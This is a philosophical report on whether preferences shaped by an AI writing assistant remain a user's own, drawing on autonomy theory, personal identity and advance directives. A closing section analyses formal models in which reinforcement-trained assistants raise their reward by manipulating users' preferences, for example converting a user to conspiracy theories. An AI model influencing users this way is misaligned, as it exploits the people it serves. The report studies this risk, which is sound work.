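Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, have tried to say when a desire is a person's own. For Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if they identify with it, which means they want to be moved by it. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to be moved by that craving. A willing addict wants to be moved by it, and *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if the craving faded, he would do whatever he could to get it back.

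Ana meets this condition if she wants to be someone who leaves her letters to an assistant. The example of the willing addict suggests a stricter check than asking if she is content, which is to ask what she would do if the service went down for a month and she started to enjoy writing again. If she would try to recover her old reluctance to write, she really did endorse it, but if she would happily carry on writing, she had only been comfortable with it.

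The best-known objection is that a manipulator could implant both a desire and the person's approval of it. Frankfurt accepted that such a desire could still be the person's own, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Critics also ask why a desire about desires should have special authority, and whether a still higher desire must support it. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) reads Frankfurt's emphasis on wholehearted identification as an answer to this regress. It may stop the regress, but it doesn't help much with Ana, because two years of pleasant use may be what made her wholehearted.

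John Christman considers how a desire arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original conditions for a desire to be a person's own. Either the person attended to the desire's development and did not resist it, or they would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Their reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman admitted a difficulty in his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). Someone might love playing the piano but hate the methods their teacher used. They would have resisted the lessons, yet their love of the piano seems to be their own.

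Christman's version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, avoids this problem. It requires that people would not feel deeply alienated from a trait if they reflected on it in light of how it arose. Someone alienated in this sense wants to repudiate the trait and feels constrained by it, as if by an outside force. The pianist meets this requirement, but a revolutionary might disown her cause if she discovered that she was devoted to it only because someone had once kidnapped and tortured her.

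Ana could take something close to this test, because software can keep records. A friend could show her every suggestion to widen the assistant's role, when each appeared, and how her drafts changed as she accepted more. The preference would count as hers if this didn't bother her, but not if she felt that someone had manoeuvred her into it and wanted to be rid of it.

Ana's reaction might depend on accidents, as Christman concedes about hypothetical tests in general. She might shrug at the record in a week when a cousin thanks her for a lovely letter, and be upset by it a week later. She might also rationalise, like Thomas Hardy's character Jude, whom Christman discusses. Jude's scruples lead him to believe that he feels only a friend's concern for his cousin Sue, when he actually loves her. And Ana would be judging the record by standards that the assistant has helped to change. Christman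 disqualifies reflection when something guarantees its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation or a schooling that left little room for questions. Ana's weaker sense of what makes a good letter may influence her answer but doesn't guarantee it, so she would probably still pass Christman's test.

Quante thinks that Christman's condition is too weak, because it excludes only deep alienation. Ana would still count as autonomous if she merely felt uneasy whenever she read the letters sent in her name. Christman can reply that everyone has some inner conflict, so hardly anyone would meet a requirement of wholehearted approval. Quante suggests presuming that people are autonomous unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. Ana's friends could sensibly treat her this way, but they would still need to know what counts as a reason for doubt.

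Alfred Mele asks whether an influence bypassed people's capacities to assess their values and to keep or change them accordingly. In his best-known example, covert manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. She may identify with her new values, and if the change is thorough enough, she may not mind how she got them. So she could meet Frankfurt's conditions and perhaps Christman's too. For Mele, it matters that she had no opportunity to assess the change as it happened.

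Ana's assistant partly bypassed her judgement. She could disagree with its reasons for a shorter letter, but the finished draft it put on the screen every time made accepting easier without giving her any reason to accept. Most people form habits like this, and experiments discussed later in this report show that users often miss an AI system's influence on them. If every such influence made a preference alien, few people would have any preferences of their own. Mele's condition is therefore easier to apply to Beth than to Ana.

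The best-known challenge to views like Mele's involves instant agents, imaginary beings who begin life with a complete set of adult values. An instant agent has no history but may reason as well as anyone. Mele discusses them alongside the question of how ordinary children become morally responsible, since no child assesses its first values before acquiring them. One reply is that autonomy requires only the absence of a bad history, rather than the presence of a good one. Nobody bypassed the capacities of instant agents or small children, because they had none when they got their first values. Ana already had well-developed capacities, so this reply doesn't excuse the assistant.

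Acquiring a value in an acceptable way may not be enough for full autonomy either. According to *Beyond History*, Mele has argued that full autonomy also concerns whether people keep a value and how it influences what they do. Ana may still believe that a condolence letter should take effort, and nobody would criticise how she came to believe it. But if the assistant sends condolences before she has heard about the death, her belief has no influence on the message.

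### Wanting what is easy to have

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox in the fable who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, which he thought compatible with autonomy. He also proposed that if people want to do something, and are free both to do it and not to do it, necessity has not shaped their desire.

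Ana was free in this sense at the start, and legally she still is. But if writing has become difficult for her, that may be why she stopped wanting to do it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people on average prefer activities that are easier for them, and that practice makes an activity easier, so practising less can change what they prefer. To find out if this happened to Ana, one could help her regain the skill and see if she wants to use it. If she does, her earlier indifference probably came from the difficulty.

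Preferences that people form by adjusting to their limits can be good ones, as when a runner with a ruined knee comes to love swimming. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many of these adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he separates them from the bad ones partly by people's own appraisal of them. This seems right for the runner. But nobody profited from the runner's injury, whereas the maker of Ana's assistant may well profit from her reliance on it. Bruckner's defence also depends partly on Ana's appraisal of her preference, which the assistant may have influenced too.

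### Proposals made for AI

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define acceptable value change without first deciding which values are good. Ammann's central claim in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends largely on the extent to which people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

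In Ammann's examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz through a cult that uses psychological coercion and drugs. Finley comes to love it after a recommendation system keeps showing them jazz videos. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and finds Finley's unclear. Ana is most like Finley. She could have stopped at any point, but she wasn't trying to change and may not have noticed that she was changing.

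Being able to stop isn't always necessary, though. Someone might book a month in a remote clinic because they would otherwise give up after two days. It's natural to say they directed the change by booking, but then we need to know how much an initial decision can cover. Ammann offers the account as a starting point, and it leaves open whether a legitimate change is a good one, since a person can freely and deliberately become more callous.

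The risk that an AI assistant will block good change is easy to overlook. Ammann imagines George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only the values he already has, it may keep him from discovering others. Ana's assistant learned how to write to her brother from the short, cheerful letters she used to send him. If she had kept writing to him herself, she might have become franker as the two of them grew older. Frankfurt's and Christman's tests would not detect this loss, because they apply only to preferences a person has, and Ana never acquired a preference for being franker with him.

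Ammann also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on what happens when people replace a rich value with a simple measure. A student who concentrates on grades may stop noticing forms of curiosity that grades don't measure. If Ana's assistant reported how many birthdays she had remembered, she might start to think of friendship in terms of that count. An assistant that keeps to its user's expectations may cause fewer unwelcome changes but is also more likely to hold the user to an old version of themselves.

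Franklin and colleagues would consult people's preferences about the change itself. These include preferences about how change may happen and meta-preferences, such as the wish of someone with racist instincts not to have them. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence undermines autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the preference it produces. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

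Ana could have stated such preferences before she turned the assistant on. She might have said that she didn't mind writing less, but wanted to keep deciding who heard from her and to know whenever the assistant proposed to do more. The assistant couldn't have influenced this statement, which is a considerable advantage over asking her at step five. But people's meta-preferences may be vague or conflicting, and they can change too. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also point out that some philosophers define people's true preferences as those they would have after calm, informed reflection, which relies on a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people think their emotions are a better guide, so Thaler and Sunstein's imagined interview, with its unlimited time and perfect reasoning, is less neutral than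 it looks.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, describe an end state they call preference inversion. A person reaches it when they prefer to go on delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided to a set standard, and deny or discount the loss. Someone who delegates because the AI does the job better, and who either keeps the skill or accurately recognises what they have given up, is delegating rationally.

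This definition is useful because we can check much of it. Ana clearly prefers to delegate. To test whether she has lost the skill, a friend could ask her to write a letter of condolence alone, and have people who don't know the author compare it with her old ones. It would be harder to tell whether she was discounting the loss. She might say, "I can't do it any more, and I don't miss it." That would be accurate if the skill mattered little to her life, but she would be discounting the loss if it mattered a lot. So we would still have to decide how much reason she had to keep it.

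Preference inversion is so far a theoretical prediction. Margondai and colleagues expect unaided performance to hold up for a while as people delegate more, then fall sharply. They say a steady decline would refute their threshold idea, but only if researchers followed individuals, because averaging people with different thresholds could make sharp falls look gradual. They also expect people to relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, though Ana might still not relearn quickly enough to write a decent letter for a funeral next week.

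### Facts that change the verdict

Ana could say she is glad after any of three very different histories. In the first, the assistant made all its suggestions openly and she can still write well. In the second, she can still write well, but the company secretly timed the suggestions for late evenings, when she was tired and likely to agree. In the third, the suggestions were open, but she has lost the skill and insists that nothing has changed.

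| Test | Open suggestions, skill kept | Secret timing, skill kept | Open suggestions, skill lost and loss denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking if she is glad | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Frankfurt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Christman | Passes | Fails if learning of the timing would make her disown the preference | Probably passes |
| Mele | Probably passes | Fails, at least in part | Probably passes |
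| Elster | Passes | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| Ammann | Probably passes | Probably fails | Doubtful |
| Preference inversion | Absent | Absent | Present |

The table assumes that Ana identifies with her preference, as Frankfurt requires. If she learned of the secret timing and didn't mind, Christman would accept the preference as her own, but Mele could still object that the company had exploited her tiredness to bypass her judgement. Christman's answer seems better for someone who has the full record and can still write, because she is now in a good position to reconsider the preference. The company's conduct was wrong in any case, and her later forgiveness doesn't make it acceptable to do the same to other users.

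The record would help her less if she had lost the skill, because she could read about every suggestion and still be unable to tell how her letters used to be better. She would need to write without the assistant for some weeks and then say which arrangement she preferred. Her approval would then be worth much more, since she would again have some experience of what she had given up. If she found writing miserable and her friends noticed no difference, that would be good evidence that she had lost little.

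It would also matter who was influencing her, and how many other people they influenced. Pettigrew thinks that when people have not decided how much weight to give their future selves, it is wrong for a government to nudge them towards new ends they would not have set for themselves. The objection is that a powerful body should not shape the aims of the people under its power, just as it should not put party propaganda in schools. Pettigrew does not object that the nudge violates their autonomy, because they may endorse the new ends on reflection. Pettigrew suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant handles people's correspondence might qualify, even if each user passed every test in the table.

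The case is hardest to judge if Ana knows the whole history and can still write beautifully, but no longer sees why a letter to someone in mourning should take any effort. Switching off the assistant would not bring that conviction back, but we could ask her why she used to hold it. If she remembers that the effort was a way of keeping a grieving friend company, and now prefers to visit instead, she has probably changed her mind for a reason. If she cannot think why anyone would bother, we learn much less from her approval, because she no longer understands one of the things she is comparing.

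## Whether earlier consent binds a changed person

Suppose that on the day Ana turned on the assistant, she gave her brother a note that said, "Do not let me stop writing my own letters." By step five she has stopped and is content. The assistant couldn't have influenced the note, but she wrote it before she had lived with the assistant, and she may reasonably think she has outgrown it. Whether her brother should act on the note depends on how much she has changed and on when a person's earlier wishes should outrank their present ones.

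### How much of a person has to last

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests our beliefs about survival by imagining a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of a patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's. If the surgeon flips one or two, the patient becomes more bad-tempered and seems to remember a little of Napoleon's life. Nothing of the patient's psychology remains once every switch is flipped. Each switch changes so little that it is hard to believe the patient would survive up to one switch but not the next. Bernard Williams used a similar example to argue that the patient survives even the most extreme change, because the same brain still supports a conscious person.

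Parfit then imagines surgeons replacing 1%, 50% or 99% of the cells in someone's brain and body with exact duplicates. The person's psychology stays the same, which suggests that people could survive without their original cells. Parfit then combines the two kinds of change. The new cells now differ from the old ones, and the more of them the surgeons put in, the more the patient resembles Greta Garbo. At the far end, the surgeons have destroyed the patient and built a copy of Garbo, so the patient clearly has not survived.

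So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, where one more tiny change ends the patient's life, or the question "Will that be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. Parfit finds a sharp line impossible to believe, partly because no evidence could show where it was. He concludes that once we know which cells, memories and traits will remain, we know everything there is to know about the case. Similarly, a club might stop meeting and start again years later under the same name. Even if we knew all about its members and rules, there could be no answer to whether it was the same club.

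Parfit also argues that we should care about psychological connectedness and continuity rather than identity. If surgeons transplanted each half of someone's brain into a different body, two people might wake up with that person's memories and character. The original person can't be identical to both, but it would be strange to regard this as death when both transplants succeeded.

Connectedness comes in degrees, and continuity cannot replace it. Parfit imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories and characters fade over about five hundred years. Such a life is continuous throughout, but its distant parts may share no distinctive memories or aims. Most of us would mind changing that much within a decade.

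Ana has lost an ability and perhaps one value, but she has kept her memories, her job and her love for her brother. By any count, she is still closely connected to the woman who wrote the note. But Parfit thinks it also matters how people regard the features they gain or lose. Someone might be glad if hypnosis removed their laziness and fear of flying, while someone who lived for socialism and Wagner's music might find losing both nearly as bad as death. If writing to friends was similarly central to Ana's life, she had a strong reason to protect it, even though the change would leave most of her psychology intact.

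### Merging with AI

People who replaced parts of their brains with AI could change far more than Ana has. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that they might end their lives without realising it. If microchips cannot support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave a being that acted like the person but experienced nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, too many changes might leave a different person.

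Many supporters of merging believe that a person is a pattern of information processing, which could continue in silicon. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern a stream makes as it flows past rocks. Schneider replies with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android has Jake's pattern and believes that it is Jake, but Jake himself gets out of the scanner still ill. Having the right pattern is therefore not enough, and Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which would rule out surviving as an upload.

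Gradual replacement seems to meet this requirement. In Parfit's example, people repair a wooden ship in harbour bit by bit, and after fifty years it contains none of its original wood but is still the same ship. Similarly, if surgeons slowly replaced a brain's cells while it kept working, the brain would follow one continuous path and could also keep its pattern.

This is a good reply to the worry about copies, but it works only if the new parts can do everything the old ones did, including whatever produces consciousness. Nobody knows whether chips can do that. Parfit's claim that some questions about survival are empty doesn't help here, because whether anyone is still having experiences is not just a matter of how we describe the result. Gradual replacement also doesn't guarantee that people will keep what they originally hoped to preserve. Like Parfit's everlasting beings, they could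 change continuously until they had lost all of it.

Ana has no brain implants, and Schneider's argument gives no reason to think she has ceased to exist. Her brother would be dealing with the same sister after she had changed her mind.

### Life stories and trusted tools

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks that when people ask who they are, they often want to know which actions, experiences and values are really theirs. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argues that these things are theirs if they belong to the story by which they understand their lives. People needn't tell this story aloud, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must broadly fit the facts.

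*Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) applies a narrative account to drugs and brain implants. When people explain a change by their beliefs and intentions, it can have personal meaning for them. A purely biochemical explanation, such as blaming an angry outburst on hunger, may make just as much sense but takes that meaning away. Leuenberger discusses Sam, who took Prozac for depression and lost the rough edges he had defended for years. He came to see what he had considered his style as part of an illness, and felt this as a loss.

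If Ana can explain that she stopped writing because her friends would rather have a visit, the change is part of her story. The change fits less well if she can only point to the finished drafts on her screen. Leuenberger thinks that gradual changes are easier to absorb because people have time to revise their stories. But Ana could also use that time to invent a flattering story, perhaps with the assistant's help. Her brother could check her account against the record of the assistant's suggestions. On a narrative view, Ana owes her earlier self an explanation for departing from the note, but she doesn't necessarily have to follow it.

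If Ana's brother decides to enforce the note, he may consider cancelling her assistant. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives a reason for caution. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up addresses in a notebook he carries everywhere, just as someone else would remember them. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and automatically trusts what he once wrote there. They add that interfering with such a tool could be as serious as interfering with the person. If Ana's assistant is part of her mind, her brother needs her consent to take it away, even if she never properly consented to relying on it. Some patients have felt a similar loss after doctors removed a brain implant.

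The comparison with Otto is imperfect because he chose what to put in his notebook, whereas the assistant writes things Ana never thought, and its maker can change it overnight. Critics of the extended mind also argue that depending on something doesn't make it part of one's thinking. Ana's brother doesn't have to settle this dispute, because taking a wheelchair from a person who needs it is wrong even though it isn't part of their body. Likewise, if Ana would lose touch with her friends without the assistant, he should not remove it unless she agrees.

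### When an earlier self should decide

Doctors face a similar question with advance directives, the instructions people give in case they later lose the capacity to decide about their treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that the usual legal view gives these instructions priority. If there are none, whoever decides for the patient tries to work out what the patient would have chosen, and considers what would generally be good for the patient only if that isn't possible. This order works fairly well for someone who is permanently unconscious, but a person with dementia may have new interests that conflict with the old instructions.

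The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, whom a medical student described as severely incapacitated but "one of the happiest people I have known". *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) explains that Dworkin asks us to imagine she had earlier refused all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now gets an infection that doctors could easily cure.

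Dworkin would follow Margo's instructions. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in seeing what one values come about. If a sailor wants his wooden boat to last, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's critical interest in avoiding what she saw as an undignified life likewise remains hers, although she no longer understands it. For Dworkin, it outweighs her present pleasures because she has lost the capacity for autonomy, which he defines as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self.

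The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that treatment can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wishes will go unfulfilled, but she is enjoying her life now. Dresser also suggests that if dementia has changed Margo's psychology drastically enough, the instructions may have come from a different person. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a change of identity. It argues that respect for autonomy requires us to honour only desires that the person still has.

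The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks that Dworkin fails to distinguish the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to run her own life but still care deeply about her family. She may have refused treatment in advance because she prized her independence, but no longer mind depending on others. Dworkin would follow her earlier refusal. Jaworska would follow the values she still has, and expect other people to help her act on them. Jaworska's view seems right for such a patient, but it is less helpful for someone who still feels pleasure and no longer values anything.

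None of these three views would let Ana's note override what she wants now. Dworkin gives an earlier self authority only when the later self has lost all autonomy, and Ana can still run her life. Dresser would go by her present interests, and Jaworska by her present values.

If Ana developed dementia and her AI assistant kept writing to her friends in her name, Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska might disagree about whether it should continue. Dworkin would have reason to stop it if writing her own letters had been one of Ana's critical interests, meaning the things she believed made her life good. Dresser would be more likely to ask whether the replies gave her pleasure now. Jaworska would ask what Ana still cared about. If that included being honest with her friends, her carers could help her dictate a few lines of her own.

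### Whether Ana has become someone else

Ana's brother might argue that he made his promise to a woman who no longer exists, so the present Ana can't release him from it. Parfit (1973) describes a similar promise in *Later selves and moral principles*. A young Russian socialist, who will inherit vast estates in several years, signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. When he is middle-aged and cynical, he asks for her consent. She may feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise.

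If someone has become a new self, Dresser thinks their old instructions carry less weight, while the Russian's wife thinks they become irrevocable. One explanation is that the Russian was giving away land, whereas Margo's instructions determine what happens to the later patient's own body. Ana's note is closer to Margo's instructions because it mostly concerns how she will live. Even if Ana had become a new self, that would be a poor reason to impose her old self's wishes on her.

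*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies of what leads people to judge that someone has become a different person. In the first, 148 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. They then rated the claim that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing else had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. When he had lost his moral conscience, the average was 4.8, the only one on the "disagree" side of the scale.

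Another study asked 209 people how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. Seventy-nine others imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change had altered the friend's true self. Both groups used a scale from 0% to 100%.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed in an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
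| Memories | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

Moral traits also ranked highest when 318 people imagined a soul moving to a new body and when 118 people imagined reincarnation. FORRT's *The essential moral self* records a successful replication in 2025. In the pill study, losing empathy for others' suffering scored 64%, while forgetting how to play the piano scored 30%. So people would probably see Ana as more changed if she stopped caring about her grieving friend than if she forgot how to write to them.

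These ratings may partly reflect whether people approve of a change. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested this with a story based on a railway worker who survived an iron rod through the brain in 1848. Half of the 140 participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and the rest read about a cruel man who became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 when the man became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The two changes were the same size, so the averages should have matched if people were judging only how different the man had become.

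In a second experiment, another 140 people read either Parfit's story of the Russian or a version in which a young opponent of socialism later wants to give the land away. The average ratings were 3.63 when he lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he gained them. The result is harder to interpret because the scale combined two questions. At one end he was the same person and could release his wife from her promise, and at the other he was a different person and could not. People who wanted the peasants to get the land had a reason to move towards "different person" in the first version and "same person" in the second.

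Approval could affect such judgements in several ways. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments in which adults took another person's true self to be morally good. On that assumption, a cruel man who becomes kind has revealed who he really was. People may also be exaggerating, as when someone who has been rude says they weren't themselves. Tobia also leaves open the possibility that the direction of a change really helps determine whether a person survives it. That is hard to accept, because a man who becomes cruel still owes his debts and is still his mother's son.

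Approval can't explain everything. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that both moral improvement and moral decline disrupted judgements of identity more than memory loss did. All four of Tobia's averages were also below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards judging the man to be the same person even when he had become cruel.

Ana's brother should therefore be wary of his feeling that she is no longer herself. If he misses her old letters, he may feel he has lost her, while a cousin who enjoys the new ones thinks she has blossomed. They could agree about everything that has changed except whether they like it.

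### Binding oneself in advance

People can have good reason to bind their later selves even if they don't expect to become someone else. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, people ask others to hold them to a present decision even if they later object. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might, while well, authorize doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time.

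Parfit explains why such requests can bind. If a friend has promised never to give you cigarettes, begging for one does not release them, because addiction impairs your judgement. But most people think that when your judgement is sound, you can always release someone from a promise they made to you. Odysseus and the patient with bipolar disorder also expect to recover, and can then say whether they are glad that others kept to their earlier requests. Ana's change has no obvious end, so she may never regain her old values and be able to thank her brother.

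Her note can still carry some weight as a Ulysses contract. Late one evening, when she is tired and wants the assistant to write to a friend whose husband has died, her brother could fairly remind her of what she asked and suggest that she wait until morning. But if she makes a considered decision at step five, he can't overrule her, though he can ask her to write a few letters first if she is out of practice.

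The note is also vague. Ana might have stopped writing her own letters when she accepted the assistant's phrasing, or only when it began deciding what to say. Her brother would have to consider what she was trying to protect. If she wanted her friends to feel that she had taken trouble over them, regular visits might serve that purpose better than letters she resents writing.

She could have written a more useful note: "Before I give up writing my own letters, make me write them alone for a month and tell you why I used to care." This would be a meta-preference about how she may change, and her brother could remind her of it. It would not commit her to her old values permanently, and Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska could all accept it as long as she could still cancel it after thinking it over. Giving lasting weight to her first self in Pettigrew's calculation would have stopped her after the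 second step, but this note would let her go further once she had tried both ways of living.

At the end of the month, Ana might still want the assistant back and be unable to say why she ever cared. Her brother could tell her he thinks she has lost something and refuse to read the letters the assistant writes to him, but he would have no right to stop her from using it.

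## Mathematical models of assistants that change their users

Ana's brother had to choose between the wishes of the woman who wrote the note and those of the woman who likes her assistant. The company that trains the assistant faces a similar choice and has to express it in numbers. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, or reward. If the reward is the user's satisfaction, an assistant can raise it by doing what the user likes or by making the user easier to please. Even if nobody intends this, training will make suggestions that shift people's tastes more frequent if higher ratings tend to follow them.

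### Reward functions that change

The standard model of such training is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, or way of choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

This assumes that the user's reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They add a set of cognitive states, each written θ, which cover whatever affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can now change the person as well as the world, so the rule for what happens next becomes

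T(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

Carroll and colleagues model an assistant that can change its user as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Its transition function gives the probability that the world moves from state *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ and the person's state from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ when the assistant takes action *a*ₜ. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

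In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if his AI system showed him some. At each step, the system either shows him one or does nothing. The original Bob scores a step with a conspiracy theory at −100 and a step without one at 10. The converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. If the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, he returns to his original preferences.

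Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Compared with doing nothing, converting Bob scores 110 points lower at the first step and 90 points higher at every later one, so it gives the higher total over three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions who can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the permanent gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward. The proof doesn't establish how often real assistants can make people permanently easier to please.

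### Whose scores should count

Over ten steps, the totals depend heavily on which Bob does the scoring.

| Who scores all ten steps | System does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Using final rewards gives the system the most freedom to change Bob. Even over a single step, the converted Bob would look back and score the conspiracy theory at 100, and his original objection would not count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to how chatbots are usually trained, in which people rate answers after reading them and may reward flattery or a confident tone. Recommendation systems that count clicks as they happen are closer to using current rewards. Both comparisons simplify how companies train these systems.

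Maximising Bob's initial rewards protects him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, and would have converted him again if he had begun to recover by chance. Maximising initial rewards can also push people to change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that maximises his initial rewards encourages him to become one and keeps encouraging him, even though he now hates it and scores every step at −10.

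Carroll and colleagues compare five other notions of alignment.

| Notion | What the system aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | High scores from the person as they would have become without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained | High current scores, without altering how the person would have developed | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves only doing nothing |
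| Myopic | A high score for the next step only | Favours clickbait, because users lose trust only later |
| Privileged | High scores from one chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Results that no version of the person considers worse than having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The myopic notion has a safety advantage, because a system that ignores the future has no incentive to invest in changing anyone. But planning further ahead can also remove a bad incentive. YouTube, for example, explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

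Unambiguous desirability is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It gives the right answer for Bob, whose original self objects to every conspiracy theory. But they also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same scores as Bob's, so under this criterion the trainer must leave her alone.

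Most people would probably be more willing to let the trainer nudge Diana than to let the system convert Bob. The paper's strongest point is probably that no formula using only these numbers can allow one and forbid the other. Telling the cases apart requires more information, such as whether Diana once asked for nudges when she was tired, and the model has no direct way to record such a meta-preference.

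Defending current rewards on the grounds that Bob is delighted for nine steps out of ten assumes that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth the same as 100 from the original. Paul questioned this kind of comparison in Pettigrew's weighted sums. If the original Bob knew how the system added up his scores, he could change his −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, and the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply.

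Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their invented examples prove that each notion can fail, but give little evidence of how often it would. For example, a case like Bob's might never arise for an assistant that only corrected Ana's spelling.

### When an assistant holds its user back

An assistant can also change the course of someone's life by keeping their values where they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that learns a user's values while pulling the user towards what it has learned. For a single user, the equations are

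dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is the user's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the values best suited to the user's social surroundings. Each is a position in a space of possible values, and dV/dt and dM/dt are the rates at which V and M change. The assistant pulls the user's values towards its picture of them with strength α, the user learns from their surroundings at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.

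Suppose society changes steadily, so that E moves at speed v. In the long run, V and M move at the same speed but some way behind. The second equation then gives V − M = v/λ, and putting this into the first gives

E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)

With the default settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user lags 20 steps behind society if the assistant does not influence them (α = 0). The lag is 40 steps at the default α of 0.1 and 100 steps at α = 0.4.

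The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of the user, v/λ, doesn't depend on the strength of the assistant's pull, α. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when it matches their values closely. A stronger pull therefore leaves users further behind society without giving them a reason to use the assistant less. The researchers call this a trust trap.

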